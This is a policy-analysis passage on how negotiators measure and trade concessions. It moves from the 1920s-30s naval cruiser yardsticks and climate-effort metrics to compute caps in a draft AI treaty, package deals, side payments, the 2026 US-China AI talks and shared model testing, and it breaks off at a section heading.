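For cruisers, the next size down, the treaty limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the total. According to Pen & Sword's summary of *Warships After London*, a naval history, the powers then competed in building "treaty cruisers" of the maximum size. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruisers, largely because the United States wanted heavy ones and Britain wanted many light ones.

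In April 1929 President Herbert Hoover's representative, Hugh Gibson, proposed getting round the problem with a formula that would convert ships of different size, age and armament into a single number. The US Secretary of State had asked the navy for such a "yardstick" as early as 1921, according to Kansas State University. The disarmament commission that heard Gibson adjourned without debating the formula, and neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it, TIME magazine reported. But the idea excited the public and helped to start talks between Washington and London.

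Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, describes how officials tried to write the formula down. Admiral Hilary Jones suggested *E* = *D* × *A* × *G*, where *E* is fighting value, *D* is displacement (the ship's weight), *A* is a factor for age and *G* is a factor for gun calibre. He assumed that a ship loses 2 percent of its value each year, so a ten-year-old cruiser of 10,000 tons would count as 8,000 tons before any adjustment for guns. The General Board, the navy's advisory body, objected that a ship's value depends on its task, so no formula could compare one class with another. The Board said that if the government insisted on a formula, it should include only displacement and age, because every further factor would give the parties something else to dispute.

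On 11 September 1929 Hoover asked the Board's secretary to apply the formula to Britain's latest proposal of 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons. The formula gave an American fleet of 21 heavy cruisers, ten existing light cruisers and five new ones. Adding the factor for guns reduced the number of new light cruisers from five to four and a half. The government drafted a message to London saying that the Board accepted a fleet of about this size, roughly 315,000 tons, as parity. The Board protested that it had only confirmed the arithmetic. That evening the Board agreed to a slightly larger fleet.

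The formula also couldn't settle how many heavy cruisers the United States should have. Britain had offered 18, and the Board had asked for 23, then 21. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald objected to 23 because Japan would claim a fixed proportion of the American number. He put Japan's share at 16 ships, and Britain planned only 15. His objection had nothing to do with fighting value, so a yardstick between two parties can fail because of what a third will demand.

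A formula also did not stop either side from claiming to be weaker. In December 1929, a British naval correspondent used the American yardstick to argue that the British navy was inferior in every category except small cruisers, according to *Powers Navy Strength*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive.

The two governments came together through ordinary bargaining. Britain reduced its demand from 60 cruisers to 50, and the United States moved up from a target of about 250,000 tons. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) described the outcome as an exchange in which the Americans accepted that Britain's many trade routes justified a larger total, and the British accepted that the Americans should have a few more of the largest ships. The magazine called this parity a fiction but thought that didn't matter.

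The London treaty of April 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divides cruisers into two classes at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches and sets a separate tonnage for each. It contains no general formula for fighting value.

| Class | United States | Britain and Commonwealth | Japan | Japan's share of US tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
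| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Tonnage is a tolerable measure within a class, so the parties mostly no longer had to compare different kinds of ships. They kept only two limited exchanges between classes. Each country could move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 percent of the receiving class's tonnage. The United States could also build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers.

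The treaty doesn't explain this odd figure, but it seems to have been worked out backwards from equal totals, not from any estimate that a heavy cruiser was worth half as much again as a light one. If the United States had swapped all three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers, it would have had 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones, a total of 338,998 tons against Britain's 339,000. The Americans probably never used the rate, since they built 18 heavy cruisers under the treaties, according to *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on the defence site GlobalSecurity.

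London also shows that counting sacrifices can be misleading. The United States would give up five heavy cruisers to come down to 18, but work had not begun on any of the five, and a newspaper report in Papers Past (1930) remarked that the sacrifice was "exclusively in blue prints". Britain's cruisers were mostly afloat, and MacDonald had already pointed out that parity would mean an American increase. A yardstick that counts only final tonnage makes this look like mutual restraint.

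The cruiser limits bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. If an outside power's shipbuilding threatened one of them, that country could exceed its limits after notifying the other two, which could then expand in proportion. Japan renounced the Washington treaty in 1934, and the tonnage limits of both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936. The yardsticks had made agreement possible for fourteen years, but couldn't keep a government in the system once it wanted a larger share.

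### Measuring climate effort

Climate negotiators have a similar problem, with many more parties. *Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts across Countries* (Pizer, Aldy and Akimoto, 2015) proposes three tests for a measure of what a country does to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions. It should be comprehensive, capturing the whole effort and nothing else; measurable, so that different analysts get the same value; and universal, or available for a wide range of countries. *Alternative Metrics for Comparing Domestic Climate Change Mitigation Efforts* (Aldy and Pizer, 2016) makes replicability a separate, fourth test but reaches the same conclusion.

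None of the six measures they examine does well on every test. Emission levels are easy to measure but depend on much besides policy. Russia's emissions were 32 percent lower in 2012 than in 1990, which would look like world leadership in climate protection, but the cause was economic upheaval after the Cold War. Measured from 1997, they had risen by 12 percent. Emissions per unit of GDP tend to fall as an economy grows, even without a climate policy. Carbon prices measure a country's effort per tonne but not how many tonnes it avoids, and energy prices don't reflect regulations such as efficiency standards. The two best measures of effort are the reduction compared with a forecast and the cost of achieving it. Both depend on a model of what would have happened otherwise, so competent analysts can disagree, and a government can inflate its forecast.

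The choice matters a good deal, as estimates by Pizer and colleagues for the pledges made in 2015 illustrate:

| Measure | United States | European Union | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions compared with 1990 | −15% | −40% | −28% | +354% |
| Emissions compared with 2005 | −27% | −35% | +14% | +117% |
| Emissions compared with forecast for 2030 | −36% | −42% | −6% | about 0 |
| Yearly change in emissions per unit of GDP, 2015–30 | −3.5% | −3.4% | −5.8% | −4.3% |
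| Cost as a share of GDP | 0.39% | 0.82% | about 0 | about 0 |

The European Union ranks first on every measure except emissions per unit of GDP, on which it ranks last and Russia ranks first. The forecasts and costs come from a single model, and under different assumptions about Chinese growth, China could face a real cost. Even so, each government could find a measure in the table that suits it.

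Aldy and Pizer therefore recommend a set of indicators, much as economists judge an economy by growth, unemployment and interest rates together. This suits a system in which countries make voluntary pledges and review one another's, but it suits a binding limit less well, because a country that passes on one indicator and fails on another has neither clearly complied nor clearly cheated. In an earlier version of their study, *Comparability of Effort in International Climate Policy Architecture* (2014), they write that which test matters most depends on the agreement. For a binding limit, measurability probably matters most.

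Climate agreements still use one yardstick despite its well-known faults. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited six greenhouse gases together, so it needed a rate for converting each into carbon dioxide. The usual rate, the global warming potential, divides the total warming effect of a tonne of the gas over 100 years by that of a tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period. Kyoto first counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and reporting under the Paris Agreement now uses 28. Over 20 years, the figure is about 80, because methane causes most of its warming early and then breaks down. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane would report 121, 128 or about 180 million tonnes, depending on the rate used.

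No measurement can show that 100 years is the right period. Yet governments have set and reported targets with these weights for decades, and each has been free to cut whichever gas was cheapest to cut. The weights worked in practice because everybody used the same ones and scientists outside the negotiations supplied them. They also had an advantage over the cruiser formula, because a tonne of methane warms the planet equally whoever releases it, while a cruiser is worth more to a navy with the bases and tasks for it. Computing power is more like a cruiser in this respect, because what developers can do with it depends on their algorithms, data and staff.

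### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed proposal for a compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence, if built with present methods, to end in human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. It is an equal cap, with the same limits for every country:

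| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training a model gets after its main training run. The draft's 10²⁴ FLOP cap on training is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that much. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

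To make the cap checkable, countries would track AI chips from the factory onwards and move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, greatly reduce the computing power needed for training, or make the agreement harder to verify.

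An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous decision. A technical body under it would track chips, test models and update the thresholds, subject to the Council's veto. In an emergency, the body's director could change key thresholds for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. Every training run in the middle band would need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors, so each government would give its main rival a veto over its medium-sized AI projects. The draft provides for measures against violators, ranging from sanctions to narrowly targeted military action as a last resort. A country could leave with 12 months' notice.

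Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with information sharing. They also concede that it would impose costs on industry and give up the American lead in AI, but think a 10 percent risk of extinction would justify both. A government that thinks the risk is much smaller, or that sees more danger in losing the lead, has no reason to accept the same cap, even if inspectors can measure it exactly.

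### What a FLOP limit measures

Computing power is an attractive yardstick because inspectors can calculate it from physical quantities: the number of chips, the operations each performs per second, and the time they run. An H100 chip in a large training run might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand of them would then reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in about a month. Sixteen would need about five years, though they would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² in 18 days. Because small clusters take so long to reach the limit, the draft can allow some to go unmonitored even though it is meant to control large ones.

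Counting FLOP requires definitions, as counting tons did. The London treaty defined a submarine's tonnage with the vessel fully crewed and equipped for sea but without fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast. An AI agreement would have to specify whether low-precision arithmetic counts in full, and whether a developer must include compute used to generate training data or to train an earlier model that the new one builds on.

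The larger problem is that FLOP measures how much computation a developer uses, not how dangerous the resulting model is. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly because of their data and training methods. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous in one respect than a far larger chatbot. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this as an early sign that their approach may become less effective.

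Algorithms also improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *n* years developers under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can reach a capability that takes 10²⁴ × *g*ⁿ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues use a *g* of 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a *g* between 1.8 and 5.3. Its data end before developers widely adopted models that reason at length, so a higher *g* today, such as 6, is also possible.

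| Yearly efficiency gain | What the 10²⁴ cap permits after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until it permits what takes 10²⁵ today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 years |
| 3x | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 5.3x | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 years |
| 6x | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 years |

After two years, the fastest rate makes the cap about eleven times looser than the slowest does. Negotiators who agree to a fixed cap therefore don't know what they are permitting, even if everyone complies.

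They could lower the cap every year to compensate, but at a rate of 3x a year it would have to drop below the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² in a little over four years. The permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and to an ordinary home computer one to two years later. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, close to two years' progress at the average rate.

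The draft limits research to slow efficiency gains. If those gains nearly stopped, a fixed compute cap would remain effective. The cap itself might help slow them, because researchers need computing power to test new training methods. But deciding whether research brings superintelligence closer takes judgement, which the parties had hoped to avoid by counting FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect it to help somewhat that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills.

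### Capabilities, safety budgets and delay

Other yardsticks avoid some of these faults. Judged by the three tests from the climate debate, they compare roughly as follows:

| Yardstick | Comprehensive | Measurable | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No, it misses algorithms, data and use | Yes, with access to chips and records | Yes |
| Capability threshold | Closest to the risk itself | Partly, and mostly after training | Yes, if all accept the same tests |
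| Share of compute spent on safety | No, it omits how dangerous the models are | The total, but hardly the share | Yes, it adjusts to a developer's size |
| Months of delay | Partly, it counts time but not how it is used | Only against an agreed starting date | Poorly, since some parties have nothing to delay |

A capability threshold prohibits or restricts any model that can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. It doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. But researchers can't reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, as Scher and colleagues point out, so a developer may discover only after building a model that it crosses the threshold. Test results also depend on how skilfully the testers draw out the model's abilities, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to try hard.

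Requiring each party to devote a fixed share of its compute to safety is like measuring climate costs as a share of GDP. At 20 percent, the leader in the first example would devote 20 units and the follower 8, so the burden would be proportional to size. It is hard to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and also easier to sell, and a developer could book the whole expense as safety. The total used to calculate the share also matters. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on superintelligence a fifth of the compute it had secured up to then, but that base became a smaller part of OpenAI's total compute as the company grew.

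Months of delay are easy to explain to the public, and they directly reflect what a racing developer gives up. But a delay has to be measured from the date on which the developer would otherwise have acted. A company whose model is running late can offer three months of restraint without giving anything up, like the American cruisers that existed only on paper. A fixed interval between two events that outsiders can observe, such as the end of training and the first release, is a better rule, though it doesn't limit how far training may go.

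A workable agreement would probably combine these measures, using each for a different purpose. Inspectors can use compute to identify which models require attention, because they can establish it before a training run begins. Capability test results can then determine what the developer may do with the model, and can show when the compute threshold has become too loose. MIRI's draft includes part of this arrangement, since its technical body may test new models to update the thresholds. Aldy and Pizer recommend a set of indicators, and this arrangement adds a rule for which indicator governs which decision.

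### Does an equal cap freeze the leader's advantage?

A follower may object that equal caps favor the leader, which already has better models. This objection is serious under MIRI's draft, because a country that has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could keep using it, and a rival whose best model took 10²⁵ would have no legal way to train a match. The leader could also keep its larger stock of chips and run more copies of its models.

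The usual reply is that a cap also stops the leader's advantage from growing. Suppose the leader's compute, now 100 units, would triple every year and the follower's 40 would double. After two years without an agreement, they would have 900 and 160, and the leader's multiple would have risen from 2.5 to 5.6. A freeze at 2.5 would therefore leave this follower in a better relative position than no agreement. Japan got a similar bargain under the Washington treaty, which limited it to three-fifths of the American tonnage but also restrained the United States, whose industry was far larger.

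If the growth rates were swapped, the two parties would have 400 and 360 after two years, and the follower would be giving up near-equality. The reply therefore works only for a follower that expects to fall further behind, or that values the lower risk enough to accept its position.

The leader has the opposite complaint, that it can no longer use its larger chip supply to train the next generation of models. Both complaints can be justified, because the draft preserves the leader's existing advantage but removes the means of extending it.

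How long the freeze lasts depends on how well the research limits work. If efficiency still improved by 3x a year, the follower could match the 10²⁶ model within the cap in a little over four years, but the same progress would weaken the agreement's protection against dangerous AI. If the limits stopped all efficiency gains, the follower would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted and would have good reason to ask for something else in return, such as access to the leader's existing models.

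## Combining unlike concessions in one package

A common measure only works when the parties contribute the same kind of thing, and often they don't. One government may offer advanced chips and the other access to its data centres, and FLOP can't measure both. Negotiators can instead put both concessions into a package deal, a single agreement that each party accepts or refuses as a whole. Political scientists call this issue linkage.

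### Why different priorities help

Suppose a leader wants to inspect a follower's data centres, and the follower wants a share of the benefits from the leader's models. Without a deal, neither happens. Each party measures its gains and losses on its own scale. The leader would gain 30 from inspections and lose 10 by sharing benefits, while the follower would lose 15 from inspections and gain 40 from sharing.

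The follower would refuse an agreement on inspections alone, and the leader would refuse one on sharing alone. If the two are joined, the leader gains 30 − 10 = 20 and the follower gains 40 − 15 = 25, so both have reason to sign without anyone having to compare the 20 with the 25.

The trade works because each party makes its concession on the issue that matters less to it. If the follower also cared three times as much about inspections as about sharing, it would lose 30 and gain 10, so it would refuse the package.

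### Adjusted winner

With more issues, the parties also have to decide who gives way on what, and how far. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised a procedure for this, called adjusted winner, and set it out in *Fair Division* (1996). Each party divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it cares about getting its way on each. The points below are invented.

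| Issue | Leader wants | Follower wants | Leader's points | Follower's points | Leader's points per follower's point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | To keep them | To lift them | 45 | 35 | 1.29 |
| Data-centre inspection | Frequent visits | No visits | 30 | 15 | 2.00 |
| Incident alerts | A broad duty to report | No duty | 15 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Benefit sharing | None | A large share | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

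Each issue first goes to the higher bidder. The leader wins chip controls, inspection and alerts, worth 90 points to it, and the follower wins benefit sharing, worth 40. The leader then hands back part of its winnings until the scores are equal, starting with the issue that costs it least for every point the follower gains. That issue is chip controls. If a fraction *t* of it moves to the follower, the scores are equal when

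90 − 45*t* = 40 + 35*t*,

which gives *t* = 0.625. Both parties end with 61.9 points. If there were eight classes of chip that mattered equally, the leader would lift its controls on five of them.

Splitting every issue equally would have given each party only 50 points. The order of the transfers also matters. If the leader had handed back inspection before chip controls, both parties would have ended with 57.2 points. Brams and Taylor prove that, if the parties assign their points honestly and the points add up across issues, the division is efficient and neither party would prefer the other's share. The parties also never have to divide more than one issue.

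### What the points leave out

The procedure implicitly compares the parties' benefits, because it counts 100 points the same for both. This affects where the transfer stops. If each of the follower's points counted double, the transfer would stop after 8.7 percent of the chip issue instead of 62.5 percent. The ranking of the issues by the ratios in the last column would stay the same, because every ratio would halve. The parties can therefore use differences in their priorities to identify which trades are worth making, but they still need a norm, or a bargain, to decide how much to transfer.

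Equal scores also don't mean equal gains over the no-deal outcome. Without an agreement, the leader keeps its chip controls and shares nothing, which is worth 55 points to it. The follower avoids inspections and alerts, which is worth 25 points to it. The deal raises the leader's score by 6.9 and the follower's by 36.9. A leader that gave 60, 20, 11 and 9 points to the four issues would be worse off with the deal, ending with 62.9 points instead of the 69 it would have without one.

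Misreporting can pay. Suppose the leader knows the follower's points and announces 36, 16, 11 and 37 instead of its real priorities. It still wins the same three issues, but appears to have won only 63 points, so it has to hand back less. The follower could do the same by announcing 44, 29, 14 and 13. Measured by their real priorities, the parties would end up with these scores, the leader's first:

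| | Follower honest | Follower misreports |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader honest** | 61.9, 61.9 | 51.1, 70.3 |
| **Leader misreports** | 75.4, 51.3 | 38.1, 38.1 |

If both sides misreport their priorities, each wins issues that matter more to the other, and both do worse than if they had split everything in half. In this example, lying helps only against an honest opponent, so before lying, a government would have to be confident that it knew the other side's priorities and that the other side didn't know its priorities.

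The procedure assumes that half an issue is worth half its points, which is often false for AI agreements. A leader may care almost entirely about its most advanced class of chip, and inspecting half of a country's data centres is worth much less than half if a secret training run can move to the other half. The issues also affect one another, because the leader needs inspections more as the follower receives more chips.

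With three parties, the guarantees fail even when every issue is divisible and everyone is honest. Suppose three governments divide three prizes. The first values them at 40, 50 and 10, the second at 30, 40 and 30, and the third at 30, 30 and 40. The only efficient division with equal scores gives the first prize to the first government, the second to the second and the third to the third, so each receives a prize it values at 40. But the first government would rather have the second prize, which it values at 50. In real agreements, an issue may also have no single winner. If India, the United States and China each want different inspection rules, giving the issue to the highest bidder leaves two governments subject to rules they didn't choose.

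### Side payments

When a party has nothing to gain from the limits, others can compensate it for accepting them. The recipient must judge the compensation to be worth more than what it loses, and the others must judge it to be worth less than what they gain. Again, nobody has to compare one side's gain with the other's.

The best-known example is the fund attached to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries had caused little of the damage, and China and India wouldn't join without help. In London in 1990, the parties created the fund to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that used small amounts of these chemicals per person. If converting a refrigerator factory cost $1 million, raised its running costs by $200,000 and saved $300,000 elsewhere, the agreed cost would be $900,000. The parties set aside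 $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if further countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund covers developing countries' costs of complying, so the parties never had to establish how much an intact ozone layer was worth to China or to the United States. They still needed someone to judge the claims, so they set up a committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision requires two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. To keep governments from building factories just to be paid for converting them, the committee refused to fund the conversion of capacity installed after 25 July 1995. The donors worried about setting a precedent, and the treaty states that the fund doesn't bind anyone in other environmental negotiations.

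An AI fund could pay for inspectors, secure facilities and testing laboratories in much the same way, because auditors can check the bills. It could hardly compensate a country for agreeing not to train a model. A converted factory still makes refrigerators, but a country that cancels a training run can only estimate what the model would have earned, and it has a strong incentive to make that estimate high.

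Many AI proposals therefore offer goods or services instead of money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The agency would also promote research and share benefits, and the chips would carry unique identifiers so that inspectors could trace them and audit them at random. Exporters could withhold the chips because few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

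Unlike money for refrigerator factories, chips offered as payment add to the capability that the agreement is meant to limit. They are also worth less to a country that can make its own. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Chinese buyers were placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, as China tried to build its own supply, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He thought that China was probably many years behind. The offer will therefore probably appeal more to countries without a chip industry than to China, whose consent matters most.

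Model access is easier to withdraw than chips, which makes it safer for the leader to offer but less valuable to the recipient. The leader may also face competition. In 2026 Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their capabilities, and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A government that can download a good Chinese model for free has less reason to accept limits in exchange for access to an American one.

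### The US-China talks of 2026

In 2026, the United States and China were discussing chips, rare earths, tariffs and AI risks, which could be combined in one package. They had approached AI differently at talks in Geneva in 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese objected to chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that those talks did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. The most concrete result before then was a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

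The clearest sign of linked concessions came around the Beijing summit in May 2026, when the United States eased some controls on AI chips, including the H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes this as part of a mutual de-escalation, which is weaker than saying that one concession was made in exchange for the other. According to China's foreign ministry, the two presidents also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments wanted different things from the dialogue. Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, while China wanted technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz (2026).

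After the Washington summit in September, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match almost word for word except that the American one uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one "AI". This is the best-documented agreement of the year, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it left open which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for sharing those reports. In November the channel was still only an agreement in principle, according to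 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The plan to exchange testing practices was less firm, because it was one government's expectation and not a joint commitment. In a speech shortly before the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States and China "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the speech.

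On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures the next day. The presidents met anyway, and The Straits Times noted that the Chinese account of the meeting didn't mention the chip restrictions.

The two governments described the results of the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is broader and does not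 commit either side to a military rule. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

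By late November, both governments had confirmed a dialogue and the intention to set up an incident channel. The military understanding and the guardrails rested mainly on American announcements, and the chip controls were a unilateral American decision. In the invented example above, incident alerts mattered least to the two parties together. If the real priorities are at all similar, Washington and Beijing settled the least important issue and left the more important ones unresolved.

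Neither government offered to slow down. *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, published by Daily Sabah, reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, and that he has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold it back in the race with China. Bessent's argument that an American lead is the best defence against Chinese models also implies that the United States should not slow down. China's public case concerns access. Xi warned in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and a general slowdown would preserve that inequality. VOA reported a more strategic reason from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who said that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

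A broader deal was still possible. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they were expected to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. They could exchange these concessions for limits on AI, but a dispute over AI could also undo them.

### When linkage fails

One unsettled issue blocks the whole package. If the parties have an 80 percent chance of settling each of four issues, and the chances are independent, they can expect to settle about three by negotiating them separately. But they have only a 41 percent chance of settling all four, as a package requires. Linking issues is worth this risk when it makes the parties more likely to settle them, as in the first example, where inspections and benefit sharing would each certainly fail alone.

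In arms control talks at Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles, but only if the United States confined its research on missile defence to the laboratory. President Reagan refused, and the two sides agreed to no part of the package. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the package, and the two countries signed a treaty eliminating them that December.

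A dispute can also block talks that nobody meant to link to it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue on shared risks if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. Their model is the maritime consultations in which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. But in August 2022, China cancelled those consultations and suspended talks on climate change after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Keeping a dialogue narrow therefore doesn't protect it from outside disputes, though it does reduce the number that arise within it.

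Every added issue also brings its own opponents. An incident channel mainly concerns safety officials and the developers who would have to report. Adding chip sales brings in chipmakers, the military and legislators who want tighter controls. According to KJZZ, Trump's cabinet was divided over selling chips to China, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour and Bessent more hawkish. Tariff concessions would bring in farmers and manufacturers. Some of these groups may support the package for what it gives them, but a group that loses on one issue has reason to oppose all of it, even if it likes the rest.

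Linking concessions can make easy cooperation harder. A government that would have shared incident alerts for nothing may start to withhold them once it sees that it could trade them for chips. Negotiators therefore do better to link only the concessions that at least one party would refuse to make without something in return, and to let the others take effect separately. By this test, inspections and chip access belong in the same package, and an incident channel can start without waiting for either.

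## Shared testing and what each party learns from it

Parties can start shared testing on its own, like an incident channel, because it doesn't require anyone to stop training models. Through testing, they learn more about how dangerous a model is and who is ahead. Knowing the danger tends to help them agree, but knowing who is ahead can make agreement harder.

### Five forms of testing

An evaluator's findings depend on access to the model, information about it, and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate these three kinds of access in a taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities. The table lists forms of testing from least to most intrusive.

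| Form | What a party hands over | Who learns what | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Test questions, scoring rules, lessons from past tests | Both sides learn how to test better | Clues to which abilities are dangerous; answers a developer could train its model on |
| Running the same tests separately | Results, usually on models that anyone can obtain | Both sides learn whether their laboratories get the same answer | Little, unless the models are unreleased |
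| Testing each other's models | Access to a model, perhaps with some safeguards off | Each developer learns about its own model's faults and its rival's | Ways around safeguards; outputs a rival could train on |
| Government access before release | An unreleased model, for a limited time | The government learns of dangers before the public has the model | Weaknesses that attackers could use; release plans |
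| Embedded evaluators | Nearly the access of an employee | The evaluators learn how the developer trains and uses its models; the public learns what they may publish | Training methods; the abilities of unreleased models |

Some testing needs no agreement. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by the Berkeley non-profit evaluator METR, lists tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR ran without the developers' involvement. Parties need an agreement to see what outsiders can't access, such as unreleased models, versions without safeguards and training records.

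### The same test in several countries

The exchange of practices that Bessent announced before the Shenzhen meeting would be the mildest form of shared testing. The international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI, has gone further. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They examined its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to invent facts not in a text it was given. Small differences in method and the model's settings changed the results.

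A second exercise, in February 2025, brought together institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts designed to draw out harmful answers about, for example, violent crime or private data. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The scores also depended on whether a human or an AI model marked the answers, because the two didn't always agree. The participants concluded that they needed translations adapted to each culture and clearer instructions for human markers.

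The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to run such tests because the methods were still immature.

China took no part in these exercises, but the findings would matter to any agreement it joined. If two honest laboratories can differ by five points on the same model, a treaty can't treat a score three points over a threshold as proof of a violation. Practising on a model that neither side owns is an easy way to learn how large these differences are.

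### Two rivals test each other's models

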